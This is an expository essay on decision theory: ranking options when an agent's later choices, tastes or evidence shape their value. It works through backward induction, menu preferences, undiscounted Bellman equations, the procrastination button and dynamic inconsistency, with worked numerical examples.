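# Ranking outcomes when an agent's own later choices shape its options

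## Rankings of outcomes and rankings of options

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that can deliberate and act but usually a person, should choose given its beliefs and desires. The standard approach starts with the agent's ranking of possible outcomes and uses it to rank the available actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains at length the orthodox rule that, under uncertainty, an agent should prefer the action with the greatest expected value according to its own beliefs and desires.

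The value of many actions depends on what the agent will do afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, whose preference depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. The same is true of waiting, investigating and thinking longer. To rank such options, an agent has to form a view about its own later choices, so the ranking refers to the agent that makes it. This is often harmless, but it sometimes leaves the ranking undefined. It also matters for the well-known arguments that rational preferences must be consistent, because those arguments rely on assumptions about what the agent will do later.

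### The basic terms

An *outcome* is a complete way things may turn out, including everything the agent cares about. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with two arrested partners who must each decide whether to confess. If one of them cares only about her own sentence, "five years" is an outcome, but if she also cares about her partner, the outcome has to include both sentences, as in "five years each".

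An *option* is something the agent can choose now, such as "confess" or "ask for another day". It may lead to further choices before any outcome is reached. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that an option should contain no information the agent is unsure of. "Buy the winning ticket" is therefore not an option for an agent who doesn't know which ticket will win, though "buy ticket 12" can be. Options should also be specific enough to distinguish every available act from every other. Schwarz finds that these two requirements often conflict, so they constrain what counts as an option but don't provide a method for listing options.

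A *preference order* is a ranking that is complete (the agent can compare any two items) and transitive. Transitivity means, for example, that someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.

An option's *expected utility* is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook's example is a wild mushroom that is edible with probability 0.8 and deadly with probability 0.2. If a good meal is worth +1, death −100 and going hungry −1, then eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, which is worse than the −1 for going hungry.

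Such numbers represent more than the order of outcomes. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences over gambles expected utility can represent. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and must also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if Bangkok ranks between Amsterdam and Cardiff, some gamble between Amsterdam and Cardiff is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble gives Cardiff a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportions doesn't change the preference between them. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

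A *menu* is a set of options from which the agent will choose later. For example, a diner who books a restaurant at noon is picking a menu for the evening. *Menu independence* requires that adding or removing an unchosen option not change which of the others the agent chooses. A diner who orders fish when the kitchen has fish and steak should not switch to steak after learning that there is also lamb.

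A *decision tree* is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur, ending in outcomes. For example, a person might choose whether to take an umbrella, see whether it rains, and then choose whether to walk home or catch the bus.

### Take 6 or wait

Suppose an agent can either take a prize worth 6 now or wait and then choose between B, worth 10, and C, worth 4. These values already include any loss from waiting. The agent ranks B first, the prize second and C last, and this ranking doesn't change.

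Waiting is worth 10, more than the prize, if the agent will choose B, but only 4, less than the prize, if it will choose C. The ranking of the two options therefore reverses solely because the agent predicts a different choice for itself, while its valuation of each outcome is the same in both cases.

An agent that now ranks B above C may still choose C later because its tastes change, it gives in to pressure, or it makes a mistake. An agent that knows it will keep its ranking and act on it can forecast that it will choose B. This forecast follows from its ranking of outcomes, so the agent can solve the tree from that ranking alone by working back from the last choice to the first.

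An agent that is unsure what it will choose later can assign a probability p to choosing B. Waiting is then worth 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p, which exceeds the prize's value of 6 whenever p is above 1/3. The threshold is 1/3 because valuing the prize at 6, when C is worth 4 and B is worth 10, means being indifferent between the prize and a gamble with a one-third chance of B and a two-thirds chance of C. For this agent, waiting is also a gamble between B and C, decided by its own later choice.

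On Schwarz's condition, "wait and then take B" should be added to the list of options, with the value 10, only if the agent is sure that it will take B. Otherwise, the agent can choose now to wait, but it can't choose now to wait and then take B.

In the example, the agent that will choose C values a menu containing only B at 10 and a menu containing B and C at 4, so it would give up anything worth less than 6 to have C removed. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents of the opposite kind, for whom a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. His agents may even prefer the union of two menus to each of them separately. Uncertainty about future tastes can produce this pattern. Ahn and Sarver, in their work on menu choice, use the example of a diner who does not yet know whether she will want salad or steak. Suppose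 she is equally likely to want either, and the dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. Either dish alone is then worth 7 to her in advance, and having both available is worth 10. If she already knew which dish she would want, having the other available would add nothing.

Ahn and Sarver identify the conditions under which an agent's ranking of menus fits its later choices from them, meaning that the agent anticipated those choices correctly. They also consider an agent that completely overlooks some of the tastes it will turn out to have. This agent still has a definite ranking of options, but it derived the ranking from a bad forecast. The value an agent places on waiting therefore depends on what it expects to do and only indirectly on what it will do.

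### Whether the ranking of outcomes can leave the agent out

Can the ranking of outcomes be a fixed input that doesn't mention the agent's choices, so that self-reference appears only in the ranking of options derived from it? It can in "take 6 or wait". The outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 4 whatever the agent does, and the agent has to predict its own later choice only to evaluate "wait".

An outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, and agents care about choosing. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "process significance", meaning that preferences may be sensitive to how a choice comes about, including who makes it. Suppose a guest would like a biscuit but won't take the last one, so she takes nothing when there is one biscuit on the plate and takes one when there are two. If the outcomes are just "a biscuit" and "no biscuit", she violates menu independence,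 because an extra biscuit that she leaves on the plate has changed her choice between them. The violation disappears if "a biscuit" is split into "the last biscuit" and "a biscuit, with one left over", but then the description of what she gets also partly describes what else she could have chosen.

Regret can also make an agent's own choice part of the outcome. In a puzzle that Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, the prizes depend on a draw from 100 tickets. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay 2,500 dollars, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay 2,400 dollars and 33 that pay 2,500, and many of the same people prefer the 33. The two comparisons differ only in what the 66 shared tickets pay, so this pair of preferences violates independence. A common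 defence is that winning nothing is a different outcome in the two cases, because in the first it comes with regret at having turned down a sure 2,400 dollars. If the description of the outcome includes that regret, the preferences are consistent with expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that one could use redescription to excuse any violation of the theory. The same concern comes up in the online discussion *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, where "VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern. One participant says the expected-utility picture assumes, among other things, that the agent cares about the external world and not about how it decides. Others reply that outcomes can include the decision process. Another commenter agrees but adds that if anything may count as a consequence, some utility function fits any pattern of behaviour, so the requirement to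 have one is trivial.

The ranking of outcomes can stay fixed even when an outcome's description mentions a choice. "Nothing, after refusing a sure 2,400 dollars" records a choice, but this only makes the list of outcomes longer, and the agent can rank the longer list once and leave it alone. The ranking is not fixed if an outcome's *place* in it depends on which option the agent will end up choosing, or on whether that option is best according to the same ranking. In that case, there is no fixed ranking of outcomes from which to derive a ranking of options.

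### Four ways into one's own evaluation

An agent can enter its own evaluation through its later choices, its later evidence, its later calculation, or the choice it is now making.

Later choices matter because the value of waiting depends on whether the agent will then take B or C. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses an extreme case, a formal agent called Self-AIXI, which evaluates each move using a model of its own behaviour and does not search through plans at all.

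Later evidence matters when an option involves gathering information. A free and infallible test of the mushroom would raise the agent's prospects from −1 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, but only if the agent will believe the result and act on it.

When an agent calculates later, it works out more of what it already had the means to know, without new information from outside. It must put a value on this thinking before it sees where the thinking leads. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proposes the condition that an agent's present valuation of an option should equal the valuation it expects to have after considering the option more carefully.

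An agent's current choice matters when the agent treats it as something to predict. For example, a driver at a junction might think "I'll probably turn left" and count that as a reason to turn left.

### Self-reference that ends and self-reference that circles

A definition can refer to itself and still be sound. The factorial, for example, is defined by the rule n! = n × (n − 1)!, together with 0! = 1. Finding 3! requires 2!, which requires 1!, which requires 0!, which is given as 1.

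The value of an option in a decision tree can have the same structure, with each step referring to a later one until the last. The value of "Wait" is the value of whatever the agent will choose next, B or C, which are outcomes with values of their own. Economists often write this as a Bellman equation, in which the value of a decision problem is its immediate payoff plus the value of the problem it leads to. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* provides equations of this form for a decision maker who is uncertain about her future tastes. If a problem has no last stage, something else must determine the values. Usually this is a discount, which shrinks the contribution of distant stages enough that, with bounded payoffs, only one set of values satisfies the equation.

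Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares circular choices with two sentences from the logic of truth. The Liar, "this sentence is false", is false if it is true and true if it is false. The Truth Teller, "this sentence is true", produces no contradiction, but whether it is true depends only on whether it is true. Gaifman considers both faulty because they lead to an unending loop.

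The arithmetical counterparts are V = V + 1, which no number satisfies, and V = V, which every number satisfies. Some circular definitions have exactly one solution, such as V = 3 + V/2, which only 6 satisfies. We find the 6 by solving the equation, not by following references until they stop. A value that satisfies such an equation, where V appears on both sides, is called a fixed point.

In Gaifman's decision-theoretic Liar, a wholly trustworthy Mr. Z. offers Adam either one box containing 10 dollars or two such boxes, and promises a bonus of 100 dollars if Adam acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but if it earned the bonus it would be the sensible choice and therefore rational, so it would earn no bonus. Taking both boxes in the hope of the bonus fails in the same way. Gaifman's solution is to exclude the promise from Adam's deliberation, so that Adam takes both boxes and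 gets 20 dollars. If Mr. Z. instead rewards *rational* action, the case resembles the Truth Teller. Adam takes both boxes and collects the bonus, but the bonus gives him no extra reason to take both, and if opening the second box cost him 11 dollars, he ought to leave it shut.

Gaifman argues on grounds of coherence that an agent's reasons may refer to the available options but not to its act of choosing among them, unless the choice is meant to signal something to someone else. The reasons may also refer to the agent's past and future choices. This rule allows "take 6 or wait".

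That verdict assumes that the later choice doesn't depend on the agent's forecast of it. Suppose the agent will choose B if and only if it now expects to, as some people keep a resolution only if they believe they will. Then either forecast would prove correct, so waiting could be worth 10 or 4, and nothing determines which. Suppose instead that confidence makes the agent careless, so that it chooses C if it is sure of B and B if it is sure of C. Then any forecast it is sure of will be wrong. If the effect is gradual, so that forecasting B with probability p makes the probability of B equal to 1 − p, the only accurate forecast is p = 1/2, and waiting is worth 7.

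## Backward induction from a fixed ranking of final outcomes

Backward induction assigns a value to each point in a decision tree, working from the last choice to the first, as in "take 6 or wait". An outcome's value is its utility. A chance point's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of the points that can come next. A choice point's value is the highest value among the points the agent can move to next.

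Suppose a job-seeker has an offer worth 6 to her that expires tonight. If she lets it go, there is a 0.4 probability that a second firm will make her an offer worth 10. She could then accept that offer or freelance, which is worth 4. If the second firm makes no offer, she can freelance or go back to college, which is worth 3.

If she gets a second offer, she will choose between 10 and 4, so that point is worth 10. If she doesn't, she will choose between 4 and 3, so that point is worth 4. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and she should let tonight's offer lapse. As in "take 6 or wait", the calculation doesn't use the value of waiting as an input.

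She could also have compared complete plans. Four plans begin with waiting. Taking the second offer if it comes and otherwise freelancing is worth 6.4, while taking the offer if it comes and otherwise going to college is worth 5.8. Freelancing in either case is worth 4, and turning down the offer if it comes but otherwise going to college is worth 3.4. The best plan is the one that backward induction found, because improving one branch never lowers the weighted average. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, describes this as combining the best solutions to the sub-problems into the best solution to the whole. With ten later choice points and two options at each, there are 1,024 plans, but backward induction needs only ten comparisons.

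### What the method assumes

The agent must rank outcomes without regard to how it reached them. Freelancing counts as 4 wherever it appears in the job-seeker's tree, so she can solve the later part of the tree without looking at the earlier part. If she would regret refusing the first offer so much that freelancing afterwards was worth only 3.2, waiting would be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3.2 = 5.92, and she should accept the first offer, which is worth 6. She could still use the method if she listed "freelancing after refusing an offer" as a separate outcome.

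Her later self must also have the same ranking for her to give a later choice point the highest of the values she sees there now. If she will by then prefer college to freelancing, waiting is worth 5.8 by her present ranking. She can still reason backwards from that predicted choice, but it is one she now considers worse.

If she updates by conditionalisation, the probabilities in the tree are the ones she will act on. Suppose the first firm extends its deadline until after her interview with the second. The interview is equally likely to go well or badly, and the chance of an offer is 0.7 after a good interview and 0.1 after a bad one. Waiting is worth 8.2 after a good interview and 4.6 after a bad one, so she will wait in the first case and accept the 6 in the second. The tree is worth (8.2 + 6)/2 = 7.1. If she ignored how the interview went and kept her original probability of 0.4, she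 would wait in both cases and average only 6.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger result by Brian Skyrms, that an expected-utility maximiser who reasons backwards but plans to learn in some way other than conditionalisation will choose a sure loss in some specially built trees.

The method also assumes that she makes no mistakes. Suppose she picks the worse option at each later point with probability e. A mistake loses her 6 if she has the second offer and 1 if she doesn't, so waiting is worth 6.4 − 3e in the original tree. If e exceeds 2/15, about 13 per cent, she does better to accept the first offer.

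Ties should not matter either. If college were also worth 4, she could pick it or freelancing without changing the value of waiting. Expected utility guarantees this in a finite tree, because swapping one branch for another of equal value doesn't change any earlier average. Preferences that don't follow expected utility may lack this guarantee. Teddy Seidenfeld devised a consistency test involving later choice points where the best options tie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that give up completeness or transitivity pass the test, while theories that give up only independence fail it.

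Finally, the tree has to end. The outcomes supply the first numbers in the calculation, as 0! = 1 does for the factorial.

### Kreps's test for a fixed ranking

An observer may know how an agent ranks menus without knowing how it ranks outcomes. Kreps provides a test for whether the ranking of menus comes from a fixed ranking of outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes and the agent has a preference order over all nonempty menus of them, then this order ranks each menu by its best item under some fixed ranking of outcomes if and only if every menu A that is at least as good as a menu B is exactly as good as A and B combined.

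A fixed ranking meets the condition. If A is at least as good as B, nothing in B ranks above the best item in A, so adding B to A leaves the value of the best item unchanged.

For the other direction, the observer can rank the outcomes by the agent's preferences over one-item menus. Suppose the agent likes a menu of only fish at least as much as one of only steak, and only steak at least as much as only lamb. The condition then makes fish alone exactly as good as fish and steak together. By transitivity, fish and steak together are at least as good as lamb alone, so the condition makes them exactly as good as all three dishes. The menu of three is therefore exactly as good as fish alone. Repeating the step shows that any finite menu is exactly as good as its best item alone, so the agent ranks two menus by their best items.

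The diner who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak fails the test because a menu with only one of the dishes is worth 7 to her, while a menu with both is worth 10. The agent that will choose C over B also fails, but because adding C to a menu of B lowers the menu's value.

An agent that wrongly expects to pick the best item from every menu also passes the test.

### Uncertainty about later tastes

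For agents like the diner, Kreps replaces the condition with two weaker ones. Adding items must never make a menu worse, and if adding B to menu A brings no gain, adding B to any larger menu that contains A must also bring no gain.

Kreps proved that a preference order over menus meets these two conditions if and only if it fits the following description. There is a list of possible later tastes, the agent takes the best item in the menu under each taste, and it adds up the results:

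V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s)

Here x ranges over the items in A, s ranges over the tastes, and u(x, s) is the worth of x under taste s, already weighted by the probability of s.

Suppose the kitchen also has soup, which is worth 6 to the diner whichever taste she turns out to have. A menu of salad alone is worth 7, and a menu of salad and soup is worth 10/2 + 6/2 = 8, so soup adds 1. Soup adds nothing to a menu of salad and steak, because one of those will be worth 10 to her in either case. It would still add nothing if the menu also had fish. A diner who likes larger menus for some reason other than uncertainty about what she will want could violate this second condition. If she enjoys having at least four dishes to look at, soup might add nothing to salad and steak but something to salad, steak and fish.

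The uncertain diner can still use backward induction by treating her later taste as a chance event. Her outcomes then include "steak when she wants steak", worth 10, and "steak when she wants salad", worth 4. Her ranking of these more detailed outcomes stays fixed even though her ranking of dishes changes with her taste.

Kreps's theorem doesn't determine which later tastes the agent has in mind, because different lists of tastes can produce the same ranking of menus. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) shows that if menus can contain gambles, the set of possible later tastes is essentially unique. Its framework also covers agents that sometimes prefer fewer options. A ranking of menus still can't separate a taste's probability from how much is at stake under it, because halving the probability and doubling the stakes leaves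 the taste's contribution to the sum unchanged. Ahn and Sarver separate the two by also using how often the agent later chooses each item.

### Trees that never end

Backward induction has nowhere to start if every choice leads to another. A saver, for example, decides each year how much to spend, and what she keeps determines the choice she faces the next year. The Bellman equation still states how the values have to fit together. For each situation,

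value now = the highest, over the available actions, of (payoff now + γ × expected value of the next situation).

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 every day for ever and has a discount factor of 0.9. The total discounted value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, and the only solution is 10. The agent could also find this value by substituting a guess for V on the right-hand side, then repeating the step with each result. Starting from 0 gives 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and starting from 100 gives 91, 82.9 and 75.61. The gap between the two sequences shrinks from 100 to 90, 81 and 72.9, and both approach 10.

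The gap still shrinks when the agent can choose among actions. Let d be the largest difference between two sets of guesses in any situation. For any one action, the expected values of the next situation differ by at most d, so the right-hand sides differ by at most γd. The highest values across actions therefore also differ by at most γd, even if the best action is different under each set. If both sets solve the equation, replacing each guess with this highest value leaves it unchanged, so d is at most γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0, and the two solutions are the same.

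Light gives a full proof along these lines for bounded payoffs, and shows that an agent that takes a highest-valued action in every situation follows an optimal policy. The proof also shows that if each action falls short of the best by at most δ, the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). For example, if γ = 0.9 and each action falls short by 0.1, the total loss is at most 1.

The values must also stay within fixed bounds. If an agent with a discount factor of 1/2 holds an asset that never pays anything, the asset's value today must be half its value tomorrow. Zero on every day satisfies this, but so does the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Only the zero solution is bounded. *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (2020) notes that with infinitely many situations, a Bellman equation can have a continuum of solutions even with discounting.

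### The button

Without discounting, an incorrect value can satisfy the equation even when there is only one situation, repeated each day. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if the agent ever presses a button, and 0 if it never does. Each day, the agent can press or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same situation, so the value V of that situation satisfies V = max(1, V). Every number from 1 upwards solves this equation, but the correct value is 1 because no plan yields more.

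An agent that takes V to be 5 compares 1 for pressing with 5 for waiting, so it waits. It makes the same comparison every day, so it never presses and ends up with 0, although its valuations are consistent from one day to the next and no day brings evidence against them. The value of waiting depends only on itself, as the truth of the Truth Teller does.

Even with the correct value, the agent may never press. If V is 1, pressing and waiting tie every day, and an agent that always breaks the tie by waiting also gets 0. These ties would be harmless in a finite tree, but here they never end, so the agent can wait forever.

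A deadline would solve this problem. If the button works for only 1,000 days, the agent chooses on the last day between 1 for pressing and 0 for not pressing, so it presses. It loses nothing by waiting until then. The same is true for any deadline, however late. Without a deadline, waiting for the last day means never pressing, which is worth 0 instead of 1.

With a discount factor γ below 1, the equation becomes V = max(1, γV). If waiting were better, V would equal γV, so V would be 0, but pressing is worth 1. The only solution is therefore V = 1. Waiting a day is then worth γ, which is less than 1, so the agent presses at once. If γ is 0.9 and the agent starts with the false value 5, repeated substitution gives 4.5, then 4.05, and reaches 1 after sixteen steps.

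The equation can also have no solution. Suppose pressing after t days pays t. Without discounting, the value on any day must be at least as high as every later payoff, so no finite number is large enough. Whichever day the agent plans to press, it would do better to wait one more. With γ = 0.9, the agent gains by waiting until day 9. On day 9, pressing and waiting one more day are both worth 9, since 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting past day 10 loses value.

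The button problem comes from research on agents that rely on their successors' reasoning. Each agent in an endless line leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later one will press it. If each trusts the next one's proofs, every agent can conclude that someone later will press, and nobody does. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a related theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. It concerns an infinite series of theories extending ordinary arithmetic, where each theory proves that the next is sound, meaning that whatever the next one proves is true. Such theories can hold only in "nonstandard" models, which contain extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the button case, a theory of this kind can imply that an agent presses on some numbered day, though none presses on any ordinary day.

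### Finding the right value without discounting

Discounting makes the solution unique by changing what the agent wants. An agent that doesn't care when it presses the button has no reason to value pressing it tomorrow at 0.9 times the value of pressing it today. *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* makes a similar point about learning algorithms, where a discount factor introduced for convenience biases the objective.

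The problem matters in practice because a wrong value for one state can lead an agent to choose badly in another. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, give an example from planning for autonomous systems. One action leads to a state worth 1, and the other leads to a state that repeats forever and gives no reward. Without discounting in the second state, the equation for its value is V = V, which any number solves. An agent that used the solution V = 2 would choose this state, although it is worth 0. Xuan and colleagues show that setting the value of such states to 0 leaves only the correct solution.

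Another approach removes the loops. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a procedure that merges any group of states in which the agent could stay forever and keeps only the actions that lead out of the group. In the button example, this removes "wait" and leaves "press", so V = 1.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) explains that when only eventually reaching a goal matters, the correct values are the smallest ones that solve the equations. Every state from which the agent can't reach the goal must first get the value 0. The smallest solution for the button is 1, which is correct, but it gives pressing and waiting the same value.

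Breaking ties in favour of pressing would work here, but the same rule can fail elsewhere. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016) considers an agent that can stay in a loop at no cost or leave at cost b. If b is positive, the agent should stay for ever. But a standard method that starts from the policy of leaving assigns the cost b to the agent's situation. Staying for one more step and then leaving also costs b, so the two options tie, and the method may stop with the wrong policy.

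A penalty for moving can limit the error without removing it. In an example from *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), an agent can stay where it is with no penalty or switch between two places with a penalty of 1. Both places are worth 0, since the agent can stay in either forever. Yet without discounting, any two values that differ by at most 1 solve the equation. If the agent thinks the other place is worth 1 more than its current one, switching looks as good as staying.

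A penalty for waiting can work better. If each day's delay subtracts 0.01, the button's equation is V = max(1, V − 0.01). V can't equal V − 0.01, so the only solution is V = 1.

*Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (Peng, Stachurski and Yang, 2026) proves a more general result for agents that pay to continue until they decide to stop. It considers only policies that stop wherever stopping costs no more than one further period of waiting. If this requirement is enough to end the process with probability one, and the expected total cost of waiting until then stays below some fixed limit, the equation has a unique solution among bounded, non-negative costs, and some policy achieves it. This covers an agent that buys one observation at a time before choosing between two hypotheses. If the hypotheses predict different observations, the evidence eventually makes the expected loss from a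 wrong choice smaller than the price of another observation, so the agent is certain to stop, although no date is fixed in advance.

These methods all assume that choices come in steps. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, shows that a theory of choices along a time axis is well-posed only if time is essentially well-ordered, which roughly means that any collection of moments has a first one. A sequence of days has this property, but the moments after noon do not, because there is always an earlier one. Suppose an agent with a button follows the rule "at any moment after noon, press if and only if you have not pressed since noon". If it presses at 12:10, it can't have pressed before then, so it broke the rule by not pressing at 12:05. If it never presses, it breaks the rule at every moment. No course of action fits the rule, even though it gives a definite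 instruction for every moment and every possible past.

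## Later choices made with different preferences

The job-seeker could work back from her last choices because she expected to make them with her present ranking of outcomes. Many agents can't expect their ranking to stay the same. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) give the example of a child who wants to be a firefighter and grows up to prefer working as a tax accountant. They distinguish between preference changes that come from learning about the world and changes in what a person fundamentally wants. An agent whose preferences will change only because it learns more can usually leave the choice to its later self. If its fundamental wants will change, the later self may follow its new ranking and choose an outcome that the present self ranks low.

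The diner who didn't know whether she would want salad or steak also expected her preferences to change, but she was content to eat whatever she felt like later. The case is harder when an agent now disapproves of what it will later want.

### Plans that their maker abandons

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each day's enjoyment according to how far away the day is. He found that if she could reconsider her best plan later, she generally would not follow it, even if everything had turned out as she expected.

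Suppose a person has 420 dollars to spend over three days. She gives today's enjoyment a weight of 1 and that of each of the next two days a weight of 1/2. If a day's enjoyment is the logarithm of the amount spent, an extra dollar adds about the day's weight divided by that amount. The best plan makes this figure equal on all three days, so it divides the money in proportion to the weights. On the first day, she plans to spend 210 dollars that day and 105 on each of the next two. On the second day she has 210 dollars left, but that day now has a weight of 1 and the third still has 1/2, so she spends 140 and leaves 70 for the third.

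Strotz proved that she will always confirm her plan only if the weight falls by the same proportion with each further day. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, she plans to spend 240, 120 and 60. On the second day she has 180 left and again divides it into 120 and 60, because she still gives the second day twice the weight of the third. Weights tied to calendar dates don't make her change her plan either. In Strotz's example, he may value champagne more on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason doesn't grow stronger as the date approaches.

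Economists call such reversals of preference dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) gives the everyday example of people who put a task off until tomorrow, then put it off again the next day. Gul and Pesendorfer point to experiments in which people choose a smaller, earlier reward over a larger, later one if the earlier reward is immediate, but prefer the larger one if both are in the future.

Strotz saw nothing irrational in such a conflict with oneself, as long as one takes it into account. A person can precommit, by removing later options or arranging a penalty for misusing them. Or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning and is now usually called sophisticated choice.

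### The potential addict

In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond describes a case he first analysed in 1976. A teenager is deciding whether to start smoking. If he starts, he will later choose between quitting and continuing indefinitely. His first choice now is to try it once and then quit, his second is to abstain, and his last is to become addicted. But smoking would change his tastes, and he would then prefer addiction to quitting.

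The tree has the same shape as "take 6 or wait", so we can use the same numbers. He currently values trying once at 10, abstaining at 6 and addiction at 4.

A naive agent ignores the coming change in his preferences. He plans to try smoking once, but after starting he prefers to continue, and he ends up with the 4. A sophisticated agent predicts that he would continue, so he values starting at 4 and abstains. A resolute agent plans to try once and gets the 10, because he keeps to the plan even though he would rather go on smoking at the second choice.

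Hammond considers the naive agent obviously irrational. He considers the sophisticated agent rational in a sense, but only because that agent recognises that he is playing a game against a later self with different tastes. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. This added a new option to the decision tree and spared him the second choice.

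### What the smoker's choices reveal

If a drug made addiction impossible, the sophisticated teenager could only abstain or try once, and he would try once. Without the drug, he abstains. This violates menu independence, because the availability of addiction changes his choice even though he doesn't choose addiction in either case.

An observer would infer from the first case that he ranks trying once above abstaining, and from the second the reverse, so no single ranking fits both. His choice also depends on more than which outcomes he can reach, because he would pick trying once from the same three outcomes if he had to make one irrevocable decision. Hammond objects that in most normative theories the structure of the tree should make no difference, and he later based a theorem on that principle.

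The violation appears only when the observer compares outcomes. At each point the teenager picks the best option by his ranking at the time. On Schwarz's condition, "try once" isn't an option for him at the start, because he is sure he would continue. His behaviour comes from two rankings, and to rank his options by the first, he needs to predict what he will choose by the second.

Changing tastes don't always show in what a person spends. The woman with 420 dollars spends 210, 140 and 70. If she were sophisticated, she would know on the first day that she would later split the remainder two to one. With logarithmic enjoyment, that knowledge changes the value of every possible remainder by the same amount, so she would still spend 210 on the first day. Someone with fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for the three dates would spend the same sums and never revise a plan.

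*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives two sufficient conditions for naive and sophisticated choice to agree in this way and for one unchanging utility to represent the shared plan. *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes* (Donaldson and Selden, 1981) shows that an agent's observed demand can neither confirm nor refute the general hypothesis that its tastes change, unless one substantially restricts its possible preferences.

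### Ties and missing best plans

A sophisticated agent needs a definite prediction of its later choices, and a tie can make that impossible. Suppose the smoker, once he had started, would be indifferent between stopping and continuing. Neither his earlier nor his later ranking determines which he should expect. This tie matters, unlike the job-seeker's tie between college and freelancing, because the tied options are worth 10 and 4 to his earlier self.

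With infinitely many options, there may be no best plan. Suppose a guest decides how much wine to drink with dinner. After less than half a litre she will stop, and after more she will carry on all night. At exactly half a litre she will be indifferent between stopping and carrying on. Beforehand, she values the wine at 1 per litre and counts carrying on as a loss of 1. If she would carry on after exactly half a litre, she should drink less than that. But 0.49 litres is better than 0.4, 0.499 is better still, and so on, so no amount is best. If she would stop at half a litre, that amount is best.

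In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari proposed treating the agent's successive selves as players in a game. In their solution, the selves' plans form a Nash equilibrium, where no self could do better by changing its own plan alone. The later self's plan includes what the guest does after exactly half a litre. Stopping there is as good for the later self as carrying on, so "drink half a litre, then stop" is an equilibrium.

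However, a game can have several equilibria. If the smoker would be indifferent between stopping and continuing once he had started, either forecast of his later choice is correct if he makes it. In one equilibrium he expects to stop, so he starts and then stops, while in another he abstains because he expects that he would continue.

Endless decision trees can produce the same problem without any ties. Suppose an agent can indulge or abstain each day. Each day's self values its own indulgence at 1, counts indulgence on the next day as a loss of 2, and ignores all other days. If tomorrow's choice won't depend on today's, today's self gains 1 by indulging, so every self indulges and each ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves the agent badly even though each choice seems to serve it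 well.

In another equilibrium, each self abstains as long as nobody has yet indulged, and a single lapse leads to indulgence on every later day. Today's self then gets 0 by abstaining and −1 by lapsing. After a lapse, tomorrow's self will indulge regardless, so today's self gets −1 by indulging and −2 by abstaining. Abstaining today is therefore worth 0 or −2, depending on which pattern the agent expects, and either expectation is self-fulfilling. A deadline helped the agent in the button problem, but here a known last day eliminates the equilibrium with abstention. The last self has no later choices to influence, so it indulges, which gives the self before it no reason to abstain, and so on back to the first day.

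### Temptation as a cost

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) model an agent that ranks menus before facing temptation. Their central axiom, set betweenness, says that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. Under Kreps's test for a fixed ranking of outcomes, the combined menu would have to be exactly as good as A. Gul and Pesendorfer let it be worse, because B may contain something tempting.

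If the menus can contain gambles, and the agent's ranking of menus also satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, then the worth of a menu A is

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here x and y range over the items in A, u measures an item's worth without temptation, and v measures how tempting it is. The agent later chooses the item with the highest u + v. The menu's value is that item's u, minus the difference between the highest v in the menu and that item's v.

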